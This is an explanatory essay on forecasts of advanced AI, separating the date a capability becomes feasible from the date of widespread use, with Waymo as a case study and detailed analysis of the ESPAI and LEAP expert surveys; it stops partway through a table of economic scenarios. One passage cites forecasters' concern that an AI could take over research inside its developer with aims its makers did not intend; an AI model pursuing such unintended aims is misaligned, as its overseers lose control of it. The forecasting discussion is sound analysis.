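# When advanced AI becomes possible and when it is widely used: two dates, and how to state them

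## What a date for advanced AI can refer to

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are estimates of when machines will be able to do most of the work that people now do, or some broad part of it such as office work. Researchers, company heads and professional forecasters publish many of them, often as a single year. That year can refer either to when a system that could do the work first exists or to when such systems actually do much of the work in ordinary firms and offices. The two events may be years or decades apart, and the length of the gap is disputed.

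A forecast from February 2026 shows how easily the two dates can be confused. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, told the *Financial Times* that he expected "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks". He added that most of what a lawyer, an accountant or a project manager does at a computer would be "fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months", as quoted in The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*. That puts the date between February and August 2027. He could mean that by then a system will exist that does this work as well as a trained professional, whether or not any firm has bought it, or that firms will have already handed the work over. Fortune (2026) took the second reading and wrote that law and business graduates have 18 months until they are "out of luck".

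Suleyman later scaled back his prediction. According to Neowin's *Microsoft AI boss no longer believes that AI will replace human workers*, he now stressed that tasks differ from jobs, and CXM's *Microsoft AI Boss Dials Back Prediction* (2026) lists the kind of task he had in mind: drafting emails, making slide decks and routine administration. The prediction now covers less work, but its date is as ambiguous as before, because "automated" can still mean either that a machine is able to draft an email or that machines draft most emails.

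### From the laboratory to the labor market

A date for advanced AI can refer to at least six events: (1) a system works in a laboratory, (2) it can do the work at a cost that competes with human labor, (3) its developer releases it to people outside the company, (4) firms, households and governments adopt it, (5) it does a large share of the work it is able to do, and (6) output and employment change. Economists call the spread of a technology through its users *diffusion*.

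The computer scientist Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on his work with Sayash Kapoor, divides the same process into fewer stages and gives an AI example for each. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are a new capability. A code editor built on such a model is a product. Individuals who use AI to make simple apps for themselves are early adopters. In the last stage, people adapt to what the technology allows, and his example is "extreme personalization". He sees a big gap between models and products, and warns that tests of a model do not show whether a product built on it is useful.

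For the self-driving taxi, most of the steps on this path already have dates. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, says the project began in 2009 with the goal of driving ten uninterrupted 100-mile routes autonomously. Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode in one of its cars in 2012 with a test driver aboard and a police escort, and again in 2014 in a closed parking lot. Waymo's *On the road with self-driving car user number one* (2016) describes his next ride, which he took alone on public roads. Waymo (2023) dates that ride, on residential streets in Austin, Texas, to October 20, 2015, and calls it the first in the world with no human driver.

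Release took five more years and came in stages. In 2017 Waymo began a program for early riders around Phoenix, Arizona. By 2020, between 5 and 10% of its rides had no human at the wheel, and the passengers on those rides had signed non-disclosure agreements. On October 8, 2020, Waymo opened the driverless service to the public in Phoenix, starting with people who already used its app (Waymo, 2020). One could defend any of these as the release date, though only the last fits the usual sense of "release".

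AI models also exist before they are released, though outsiders seldom see this gap. In 2026, METR, an independent group that assesses AI risk, spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the evidence included test scores for three internal models better than any the public had seen. Estimates based on the products on sale would have dated those capabilities too late.

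The date of competitive cost is the hardest of the driverless taxi's dates to fix, because it depends on which costs are counted. City News Service's *China's Robotaxi 'Profit Milestone' Depends on How You Calculate It* reports that Waymo takes in 15 to 17 dollars a trip on average, slightly less than local Uber rates, but this doesn't show what a trip costs Waymo to provide. In the same article, Pony.ai announced a monthly operating profit per vehicle in two cities. WeRide tripled its robotaxi revenue in 2025 to 148 million yuan, but spent 1.4 billion yuan on research and development and reported an adjusted net loss of 1.25 billion. Driverless taxis in some Chinese cities have therefore reached competitive cost if only the running of each car is counted, but WeRide had not reached it if all of the company's costs are included. Empty miles and remote staff also add to operating costs. *Waymo's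 California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites regulator's data showing that in the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars in California drove 47.9% of their miles with no passenger, and remote staff stepped in about four times per hundred rides.

Use has meanwhile become substantial. Hubbard counts 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, or roughly 357,000 a week. iXBT's *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (2026), citing Business Insider, reports an estimate by the analytics firm YipitData that in June Waymo took 15% of the value of ride-hailing bookings in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix. The last event, a change in employment, has no date. A Waymo trip may replace an Uber trip, a bus ride or a drive in one's own car, or it may be a trip nobody would otherwise have taken. iXBT notes that analysts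 would need drivers' trips, hours and hourly earnings for the same areas to tell these cases apart, and that the public data do not allow it.

The six events need not come in the order given. Waymo began offering rides to the public well before anyone could show that a driverless taxi was cheaper than one with a driver, and a company with rich owners can sell at a loss for years. Use can also fall. Waymo stopped driving on freeways for more than two months in 2026, and its California rides fell 3% from the second quarter to the third.

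### The two dates and the time between them

Three parts of this sequence matter most for forecasts. The *feasibility date* is the first date when someone has built, or could build, a system that can do the specified work at a competitive cost. *Widespread deployment* means that such systems do a stated, large share of the work they could do. The *deployment lag* is the time between the two.

None of these dates has a value until someone specifies the details, and it can change greatly depending on the first of them, the work to be done. The self-driving taxi is an example. The car of 2015 had a top speed of 25 miles an hour. By 2020 its successors carried paying passengers on high-speed roads across an area larger than San Francisco. Driving on any road in any weather is a further task. A forecast of "self-driving cars by" some year is ambiguous unless it specifies which of these counts.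 The same is true of "office work", which might mean routine email or the whole of an accountant's job.

The share needs both a number and a denominator. YipitData's 15% is Waymo's share of ride-hailing bookings by value within its service areas. Its share of all car journeys in the same cities would be far smaller. The service areas also grew over the period, so part of the rise in Waymo's share reflects a change in what YipitData was measuring.

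If widespread deployment means 15% of ride-hailing bookings in Phoenix, Waymo had reached it by June 2026. The lag was at most ten years and eight months from the Austin ride, or at most five years and eight months from the public opening in Phoenix. If the threshold is half of all bookings, Waymo has not yet reached it. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about Waymo and still disagree by a factor of two about how long its deployment took.

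Some writers do state their thresholds. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He defines the "diffusion gap" as the time from then until AI does half of them. These definitions specify the type of work and the share of jobs, but not the cost. A system that could do a lawyer's job for ten times a lawyer's salary would therefore mark the start of his diffusion gap, but not the feasibility date as defined here.

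"Feasible" has two senses. In the stricter sense, a system is feasible once somebody has built it and it runs. In the looser sense, it is feasible once people know how to build it and could do so with available means, even if nobody has. The looser date can never be later than the stricter one, and it may be much earlier if a company lacks the money or permission to build the system, or chooses not to. The looser date is also much harder to check, because people can test an existing system, while a claim that someone could build one depends on the budget and time the speaker has in mind. Survey wording varies between the two senses. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports a survey of AI researchers, describes high-level machine intelligence as achieved when unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", while its other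 main milestone, full automation of labor, concerns machines that someone could build. The instruction to respondents was "Think feasibility, not adoption".

### How to read a forecast

Most forecasters spread their probability over many years and leave some for "never". The single year in a headline is a summary of that spread, and different summaries of the same spread can be years apart.

For example, a forecaster might think that some system could arrive soon, but can also imagine obstacles that would delay it for a long time.

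| Year from now | Chance that it arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 15% | 45% |
| 4 | 10% | 55% |
| 5 | 8% | 63% |
| 6 | 7% | 70% |
| 7 to 14 | 2.5% in each year | 90% by the end of year 14 |
| Later, or never | 10% in all | |

The *mode* is the single most likely year, here year 2. The *median* is the date by which the chance reaches 50%, about halfway through year 4. A *percentile* is the same kind of date for any chosen chance. The 10th percentile here is the end of year 1 and the 90th is the end of year 14, so this forecaster gives an 80% chance that the system arrives in the thirteen years between them. The mode falls before the median because the spread is lopsided, or *skewed*, since arrival cannot come earlier than today but can be delayed without limit. The forecaster can therefore name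 year 2 as the most likely year and, without contradiction, give a 70% chance that the system arrives after it.

In real forecasts, the most likely year can come before the median. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that basically everyone on the team saw the story's timing as close to the most likely year. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives later medians for AGI, 2028 for the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, and 2031 for Lifland.

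Many forecasts are also *conditional*, meaning that they hold only if a stated assumption is true. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote in November that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. By this term they mean, roughly, a system good enough that a company would sooner dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. The probability without the condition can be quite different. For example, a forecaster might give a 60% chance of arrival by some date if nobody slows development down and 10% if somebody does, and think a slowdown 30% likely. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%, so anyone who repeats the 60% figure without its condition wrongly implies that the forecaster thinks arrival by that date is more likely than not.

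Any estimate of the deployment lag is conditional in the same way, since it applies only if advanced AI becomes feasible. Adding the median lag to the median feasibility date does not, in general, give the median date of widespread deployment.

### Positions on the gap

Narayanan and Kapoor expect a long lag. They regard AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet and, according to a course page at Aalborg University, expect its effects to unfold gradually over decades. Others think AI will spread much faster than its predecessors, partly because a capable system could do much of the work of installing itself. Alexander takes this possibility seriously and gives even odds that his diffusion gap will last less than ten years.

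Lifland and colleagues focus on the earlier date. They worry that a system will take over AI research inside its developer and build its own successors, and that its makers will have failed to give it the aims they intended or a foreign state will steal it. Both dangers could arise before law firms or hospitals adopt advanced AI, so someone who expects offices to take thirty years to change could accept this argument without revising that estimate.

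## What AI researchers say about when it will be possible

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is the longest-running series of forecasts by AI researchers, and it concerns the feasibility date. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run it four times since 2016, each time with people who publish at leading AI venues. Respondents are always asked when machines will be able to outdo people at all tasks, and when they will be able to do so in all occupations. The forecast date for occupations has always been much later, by 56 years in the latest survey and by 104 years in the 2022 survey. Both questions told respondents to leave adoption aside, so the gap is not an estimate of how long firms will need to adopt the technology.

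### Four surveys and their dates

In a well-known survey that preceded ESPAI, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups of AI researchers in 2012 and 2013 when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Of the 549 people they invited, 170 replied, and the median answer for a 50% chance was 2040. ESPAI used the same term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but defined it more strictly, requiring machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans. Because the definitions differ, the first ESPAI date, 2061, doesn't show that researchers had become more cautious since 2013.

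The second ESPAI milestone, full automation of labor (FAOL), concerns occupations. Each date below is when a milestone has a 50% chance of having been reached, according to the combined answers.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI | FAOL | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | late 2130s | about 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
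| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the 2016 result for occupations as roughly 120 years, or the late 2130s. The HLMI date from 2022 appears in print as both 2059 and 2060 because AI Impacts first published 2059, then got 2060 when it changed its code and cleaned the data again.

The figures for the latest survey come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site. In its own notice, AI Impacts confirms the sample of 1,580 and announces that advanced AI will come "sooner than we thought", but gives neither date. (The notice also calls the survey the largest of its time, which seems inconsistent with the 2,778 respondents of 2023.) Portfolio reports that the team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 and got 2,052 replies, some of them from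 people it had invited by mistake and then removed. The team collected the answers in December 2024, and the results came out 21 months later, in September 2026. The respondents had seen none of the models of 2025 and 2026, so 2042 may not reflect the current view of AI researchers.

Most of the change in the HLMI date came between 2022 and 2023, when it moved thirteen years earlier in fourteen months. It had moved by only one year in the previous six, and it moved another five years earlier by the end of 2024. The 2023 survey drew on six venues, while the earlier ones drew on two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The wider sample could in principle explain the jump, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the 2023 respondents from those two conferences held very similar opinions to the full sample. Almost all the questions were also the same as in 2016 and 2022, according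 to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

Opinion moved very unevenly between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. They shared 32 questions about particular tasks, such as folding laundry or beating novices at Atari games. Forecasts for these tasks moved one year earlier on average, though 11 of the 32 moved later. Over the same fourteen months, the date for all tasks moved thirteen years earlier and the date for all occupations 48 years earlier. Researchers had learned a little about the tasks they could picture but revised the distant dates far more, which suggests that they were not very confident in those dates.

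### What the two questions ask

The HLMI question covers every task and is about feasibility, not adoption. It excludes "aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", with jury service as the example.

The FAOL question calls an occupation fully automatable once unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than people, with the same exception for jury service and the same instruction about feasibility. Full automation of labor is reached "when for any occupation, machines could be built" to do the work better and more cheaply. The machines don't have to be built or bought, so a world in which human surgeons, drivers and accountants all still had their jobs would count if such machines could be built for every occupation.

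The name "full automation of labor" (FAOL) sounds like a description of an economy, and specialists misread it too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a report written to help decision-makers interpret such forecasts, says the FAOL estimate "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", but the question does not require any deployment.

Taken literally, the wording is even a reason to expect an earlier date for occupations, because "could be built" is the looser of the two senses of feasible. The survey's questions about single tasks use this looser sense: a task counts as feasible if "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year", and respondents were to ignore whether any lab would choose to.

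Both milestones are also very demanding, because they require machines to be able to do all work. They match the feasibility date as defined earlier in that each definition includes cost. But a machine that outperformed people at 95% of tasks and was very bad at the rest would not count as HLMI. A forecaster could consistently expect AI to do most office work by 2030 and still answer 2042 or 2060.

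### How the answers become a single year

No respondent was asked simply to name a year. AI Impacts asks each person for three pairs of a year and a probability, and it does so in two ways. Half of the respondents get *fixed probabilities*: in how many years will there be a 10% chance that the milestone is feasible, a 50% chance, and a 90% chance? The other half get *fixed years*: how likely is it within 10 years, 20 years and 50 years? (For HLMI the last figure is 40, a slip in an earlier survey that the team has kept so that the results stay comparable.)

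Three points do not make a full forecast, so the next step is to draw a curve through them. The team uses the cumulative *gamma distribution*, a family of curves that start at zero today and climb towards 100%. Two numbers fix each curve, a shape *k* and a scale *θ*. With *k* = 2 the chance that the milestone has arrived after *t* years is

F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/θ) · e^(−t/θ)

Suppose a respondent gives a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 25 and 90% within 60. A curve with *k* = 2 and *θ* = 15 years reaches those levels after about 8, 25 and 58 years. It misses two answers slightly because a curve with two adjustable numbers generally cannot pass through three points.

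Every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%, so the method cannot directly record a respondent's belief that the milestone may never arrive. When someone wrote "never" or "infinity", the team entered 100 million years and found that the results did not depend on the exact size of that number.

Finally, the team takes the mean of the probabilities from all the respondents' curves for each future year. These means form the aggregate curve, and the published date is the year in which that curve crosses 50%.

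Averaging the curves gives a different result from averaging the respondents' own dates. If three researchers' 50% dates lie 10, 20 and 200 years away, and their gamma curves are of the simplest kind (*k* = 1), the mean of their dates is 77 years, because the one distant answer raises it. The median is 20 years, and the averaged curve crosses 50% after between 25 and 26 years. All three figures are valid summaries of the same opinions. For full automation of labor in the 2016 survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives 100 years as the median of the individual answers, about 20 years sooner than the date from the averaged curves.

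The choice between fixed years and fixed probabilities matters more. In 2023, people who got fixed probabilities put HLMI 17 years away, and people who got fixed years put it 34 years away. The versions were assigned at random and asked about the same event, so the form of the question alone doubled the estimate. Earlier surveys had shown the same pattern. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, and the team gives them equal weight, which produces the combined estimate of 24 years, or 2047.

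The fixed-years version has a further weakness for full automation of labor. Its longest horizon is 50 years, or 2073 for someone who answered in 2023, while the published 50% date is 2116. If a respondent gives 10% within 10 years, 18% within 20 and 40% within 50, a gamma curve fitted to those points crosses 50% after about 68 years, a figure the respondent never gave and might reject. For the half of the sample that got this version, any 50% date beyond 2073 is extrapolated from a curve that the analysts chose for convenience.

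Tom Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 answers to see how much such choices matter, and AI Impacts published an account of the work in December 2024, with new charts and open-source code. He replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass exactly through each person's three points, and the aggregate changed little. He preferred the median of the curves to their mean, but considered the mean reasonable too. His largest departure was to pool the answers about tasks and occupations into one forecast. He argued that they concern much the same thing and that people mostly repeat the earlier date. An equal-weight average of the two published curves would reach 50% somewhere between their separate dates of 2047 and 2116. The exact pooled date matters less than the width of that range, because choosing which of the two dates to quote changes the forecast by decades.

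### Why the date for occupations is so much later

An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation. By that reasoning, full automation of labor should arrive no later than HLMI. Grace's team call the gap surprising and say they do not know why it exists. According to Portfolio, they were still unsure after the latest survey.

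The 69-year gap must come from what the two groups read and how they understood it, not from differences between the respondents. The team assigned the questions at random, and 1,714 people answered on HLMI and 774 on full automation of labor in 2023, too many for chance to produce a gap that large. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* lists several possible explanations.

One explanation is that an occupation is more than its tasks. A project manager writes emails, makes schedules and attends meetings, but also has to notice which of these matter and answer for the result. Respondents may have pictured "tasks" as short and self-contained, perhaps done at a screen, and "occupations" as long, messy and physical. This is probably partly right. However, respondents to the same survey gave a 50% chance that a machine would be able to install the electrical wiring in a new home within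 17 years. That answer is hard to explain if they thought physical work would delay automation until the next century.

The HLMI question also differed in asking respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". People who expect a war or a collapse could therefore give a later date for full automation of labor without disagreeing about the technology. In 2023 the aggregate forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so the chance by 2037 was somewhere in between, say 30%. For full automation of labor, the chance by 2037 was 10%. If the assumption about science explained the whole gap, respondents would have to believe that science has only about a one in three chance of reaching 2037 without a major disruption. Nothing else in their answers suggests they are that pessimistic. The median respondent put the chance that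 AI causes human extinction, or something similarly permanent, at 5%.

The order of the questions looks like a more promising explanation. Respondents who were asked about full automation of labor first gave dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. They most often named one in computing or mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77), healthcare (56) and management (49). By the time they reached the main question, they had a hard case in mind. The HLMI group did no such exercise. Their answer should also have depended on the last task to be automated, because they were asked about every task, but it is easy to answer such a question by thinking of a typical task.

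The HLMI group may not have searched for the slowest task. In the 2023 survey, the 50% date for solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was 27 years away, three years later than the date for machines that beat people at everything. The two answers can be consistent, since a machine could be a better mathematician than any human and still fail to solve a particular problem. But it seems likelier that people give later dates when they consider a hard example than when they consider the general case.

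Respondents may still have ignored the instruction and thought about adoption. Grace's team mention this possibility, and the misreading in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* shows how easily people make this mistake. If some respondents did make it, part of the gap reflects beliefs about deployment. The survey can't show how large that part is, but there are two reasons to doubt that it is most of the gap.

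In 2023 the 10% dates for tasks and occupations were only ten years apart (2027 and 2037), while the 50% dates were 69 years apart. If respondents were simply adding several decades of adoption to their date for the technology, the 10% dates would also be several decades apart.

The gap also shrinks as the technology comes closer. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date moved forward by thirteen years and the date for full automation of labor by 48. In the following survey, they moved forward by five and 18 years. If respondents were adding a fixed delay for adoption, both dates would have moved by the same amount. The ratio between them has stayed roughly constant. Counted from the year of each survey, full automation of labor was 3.7 times as far away as HLMI in 2022, 3.9 times in 2023 and 4.1 times in 2024. Three surveys are not many, and the ratio was lower in 2016, at about 2.7. Still,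 this is roughly what one would expect if the occupations question led people to multiply their estimate, much as the fixed-years version doubles it.

The available evidence therefore favors the examples people had in mind as the main explanation, with the vagueness of "task" and "occupation" contributing somewhat. It can't settle the matter, because the list of occupations, the missing assumption about science and the word "occupation" all appeared in the same block of questions. AI Impacts could easily separate their effects by giving some of the HLMI group the list of occupations first. To learn what researchers think about the deployment lag, it would have to ask the same people when machines could do a particular kind of work and when machines will do a stated share of it.

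### A newer forecast, with a condition attached

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) puts the same questions to AI experts, *superforecasters* (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. In a survey that ran from April 20, 2026, into May, it asked about artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree, before 2100, that such AI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

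It would be a mistake to say that experts give AGI a 50% chance by 2050. The date applies only to the futures in which AGI arrives this century, and the experts leave a 20% chance that it doesn't. For a forecaster who holds exactly the two median views,

P(AGI by 2050) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(by 2050, if before 2100) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

The unconditional chance by 2050 is 40%. This forecaster's unconditional median is the year in which the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That year depends on the rest of the forecast. If the remaining half of the conditional probability were spread evenly from 2050 to 2100, the median would be 2062 or 2063. If more of it fell in the 2050s, as seems likely, the median would be earlier.

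Even the 40% holds only for this imaginary forecaster. The 80% and the 2050 are each a median across the panel, and different people may stand in the middle for each. Consider a panel of three:

| Expert | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| C | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 50% |

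The medians in the two middle columns multiply to 40%, but the median expert's overall chance is 50%. Without the individual answers, it is impossible to tell how far the real panel departs from that product, but "about 40% by 2050" is a fair approximation, and better than assuming a 50% chance by 2050.

The LEAP experts gave a date of 2050 or later for AGI, while the ESPAI researchers gave 2042 for machines that beat people at everything. LEAP's question should have produced the earlier date, because its AGI needs no robots and has to beat only the 90th-percentile professional, and because the experts answered 16 months later, after further progress. The form of the questions may explain some of the gap. ESPAI's HLMI date assumes that science continues without disruption, and its gamma curves leave no direct room for "never", both of which make the date earlier. LEAP allows for both possibilities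 and also requires most of a panel to agree that AGI exists, which could happen years after it is first built. Differences in who answered presumably explain the rest.

LEAP's forecasters expect narrower abilities much sooner. METR measures AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete, based on how long a human expert would take. The median expert on the panel gave a 50% chance that by 2030 some model will succeed at 80% of tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. When the survey opened, the best model managed 80% success only on tasks of about an hour and a half. These experts therefore expect AI to complete day-long software tasks some twenty years before it surpasses professionals across all office work. If they are right, a single "date for advanced AI" leaves out two decades of intermediate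 systems, each of which could be feasible and in use long before that date.

### Who is missing from the samples

Between 79% and 90% of the people whom ESPAI invited did not answer. A commenter on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, argued that many AI researchers don't worry much about the risks of AI, may never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently. To reduce this kind of bias, Grace's team described the subject only vaguely in the invitations, so that it would not attract enthusiasts. They also offered everyone $50, after a trial in which offering payment drew many more replies. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* compares those who answered with those who did not, and reports that most groups responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about characteristics that can be identified from outside, but less so about opinions, because nobody knows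 what forecasts the people who did not answer would have given.

Portfolio reports the survey team's view that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies publish less and less at the venues from which the survey draws its invitation list. These employees see new models before anyone else does. Company leaders also tend to expect faster progress, and in the same article the median LEAP expert expects considerably less than the heads of the leading laboratories do. A sample with more laboratory staff would probably have given earlier dates, though employees also have a stake in their product's success. The survey also doesn't draw on specialist robotics conferences, which matters because the question covers every occupation, including physical ones such as plumbing.

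Where respondents come from also affects the date. In 2023, people who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, a gap more than twice as large as the shift in the whole survey's date over the following year. A modest change in the mix of countries could therefore look like a change in researchers' views.

Polls of other researchers give different answers. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five, so about two-thirds placed it no later than 2031. Yet 52.4% also said that AGI will take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is tiny, and the definition requires only a system that matches a well-trained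 person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, so the poll is not evidence that ESPAI's respondents have since brought their date forward by a decade. It does show that a fair number of researchers think the feasibility date has already passed under a lenient enough definition.

The ESPAI respondents are experts in AI research, but Grace's team point out that they may lack both skill at forecasting and knowledge of the non-technical factors that shape AI's course. A larger sample would not fix this. Such factors matter because both definitions require machines to be cheaper than human workers. Whether a robot electrician is cheaper than a human one, for example, depends on wages, repair bills and the price of electricity, and machine-learning researchers may have no special knowledge of these.

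## What forecasters expect of adoption

No well-known survey seems to have asked experts directly when human-level AI will be widely used. AI Impacts (2022) told respondents to ignore adoption. LEAP's question about AGI, the source of the 2050 date, comes a little closer. The Forecasting Research Institute specified a commercially available system that costs at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. The date such a system arrives is still roughly a release date, because few firms would pay five times as much for the same work.

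A survey that Ross Gruetzemacher, David Paradice and Kang Bok Lee carried out at three AI conferences in 2018 asked what share of the tasks people are paid to do AI could automate, whether or not anyone used it. The median respondent thought that AI could already automate about a fifth of those tasks, and that the figure would rise to 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The median forecasts gave even odds that AI would be capable of 90% of them within 25 years and 99% within 50. The survey therefore gives a series of feasibility dates, one for each share of paid tasks. A deployment forecast would give dates for when AI actually does those shares.

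Adoption forecasters instead mostly estimate how much of some activity will involve AI in a given year, or what will happen to growth and employment if AI reaches a given level.

### How much use, by when

LEAP has asked several questions of the first kind. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports its first three surveys, from a panel of 339 experts. One question was what percentage of US work hours "will be estimated as assisted by generative AI" at the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030. The answer will come from a future edition of a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study, in which workers report their own use, or from a similar study. For 2030, the median forecast was 18% among experts and 10% among the public. Superforecasters answered much as the experts did.

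The experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them forecast 9% or less, and a quarter forecast 30% or more. Each expert also gave a range for their own forecast. The typical expert's middle range was 9% to 28%, about as wide as the spread between experts.

The panelists also started from a figure that was soon revised. The question gave the share of assisted hours in September 2024 as 2%, but a later version of the underlying study gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Their forecast of 18% was nine times the figure they saw, but only a little over four times the newer midpoint. If they reached 18% by multiplying the current level by nine, the newer midpoint would have led them to about 37%, but if they estimated the 2030 level directly, they would still have said 18%. The published numbers don't show which method they used.

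"Assisted" is also a weak standard, because it counts any time a person works with AI, however little of the work the AI does. And the denominator is all work hours, regardless of what AI can do by then. A share of 18% would be almost complete deployment if AI in 2030 is useful in 20% of work hours, but an early stage if it is useful in 90%. Estimating a deployment lag from this forecast would therefore require a matching forecast of AI's abilities.

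LEAP's other questions about use have the same limit, though some concern narrower activities. The median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030, up from 0.27% at the end of 2024, while the public expected 12%. A 20% share nationwide is much harder to reach than Waymo's 15% share in San Francisco. Experts also expected 15% of adults to use AI for companionship every day by 2030 and 30% by 2040, compared with 6% in a July 2025 poll.

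The question about medicines shows how a lag can enter a forecast. Experts and members of the public estimated what percentage of sales of recently approved US drugs would come from drugs discovered with AI methods available after 2022. For 2040, the median expert said 25% and the public 15%, but for 2027 the public tended to give higher figures than experts. Experts probably expected little in the first few years, however good the AI was, and more later, because they know how long a new drug spends in trials.

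The public generally expected less AI progress and use than the experts did. In 68 forecasts where a higher number clearly means more progress or use, the public's forecast was lower than the experts' in 71% and higher in 21%. Differences among computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers were small and rarely statistically significant.

The public's lower figure for work hours may reflect doubts about what AI will be able to do, rather than a belief that firms will be slow to use it. The public also expected less of the technology itself. The median expert forecast that AI would score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while the median member of the public forecast 50%.

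LEAP asked panelists to describe in their own words what might hold adoption back, then grouped the answers into nine barriers: unreliable systems, cultural resistance, regulation, cost, poor data, the difficulty of fitting AI into existing workflows, too few uses, too few people with the skills, and a backlash against AI's social effects. In the next survey, LEAP asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that each barrier had significantly slowed adoption "relative to popular expectations" in 2025. The answers are hard to turn into a lag because they depend on what people expected. If everyone in 2025 expected regulation to delay medical AI by ten years, and it did, regulation would not count as a barrier.

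### Holding ability fixed

A single forecast of growth or employment has the same ambiguity as a forecast of use. Suppose one economist gives a 50% chance that AI becomes extremely capable by 2030 and expects growth of 3% a year if it does. Another gives only a 10% chance but expects 7% growth in that case. Both expect 2% otherwise. Their overall forecasts are

0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 2% = 2.5%

0.1 × 7% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.5%

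The forecasters agree on the headline number but on almost nothing else. To see where they disagree, one has to ask each of them both how likely capable AI is and what would happen to the economy if it arrived.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked both. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 who work on AI policy), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. It described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030:

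- **Slow:** AI can write a literature review as well as a capable PhD student and handle half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. Robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
- **Rapid:** AI outperforms all freelance software engineers, paralegals, clerical workers and customer service agents. It can compress years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

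The survey told participants that the scenarios described capability, not adoption, and that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of integration could delay real use. An ability counted only if AI could match the cost and reliability of today's humans. So in the rapid scenario, the feasibility date for a very large part of human work is no later than 2030.

The economists' answers show how the pieces combine. Each probability is the average chance they gave that a panel of experts would judge that scenario the closest match to reality. The other figures are medians.

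| Scenario for 2030 | Probability | GDP growth per year, 2025–29 | Work hours assisted by AI, 2030 | Work hours assisted by AI, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% | 8.0% | 25.0% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% | 12.9% | 44.7% |
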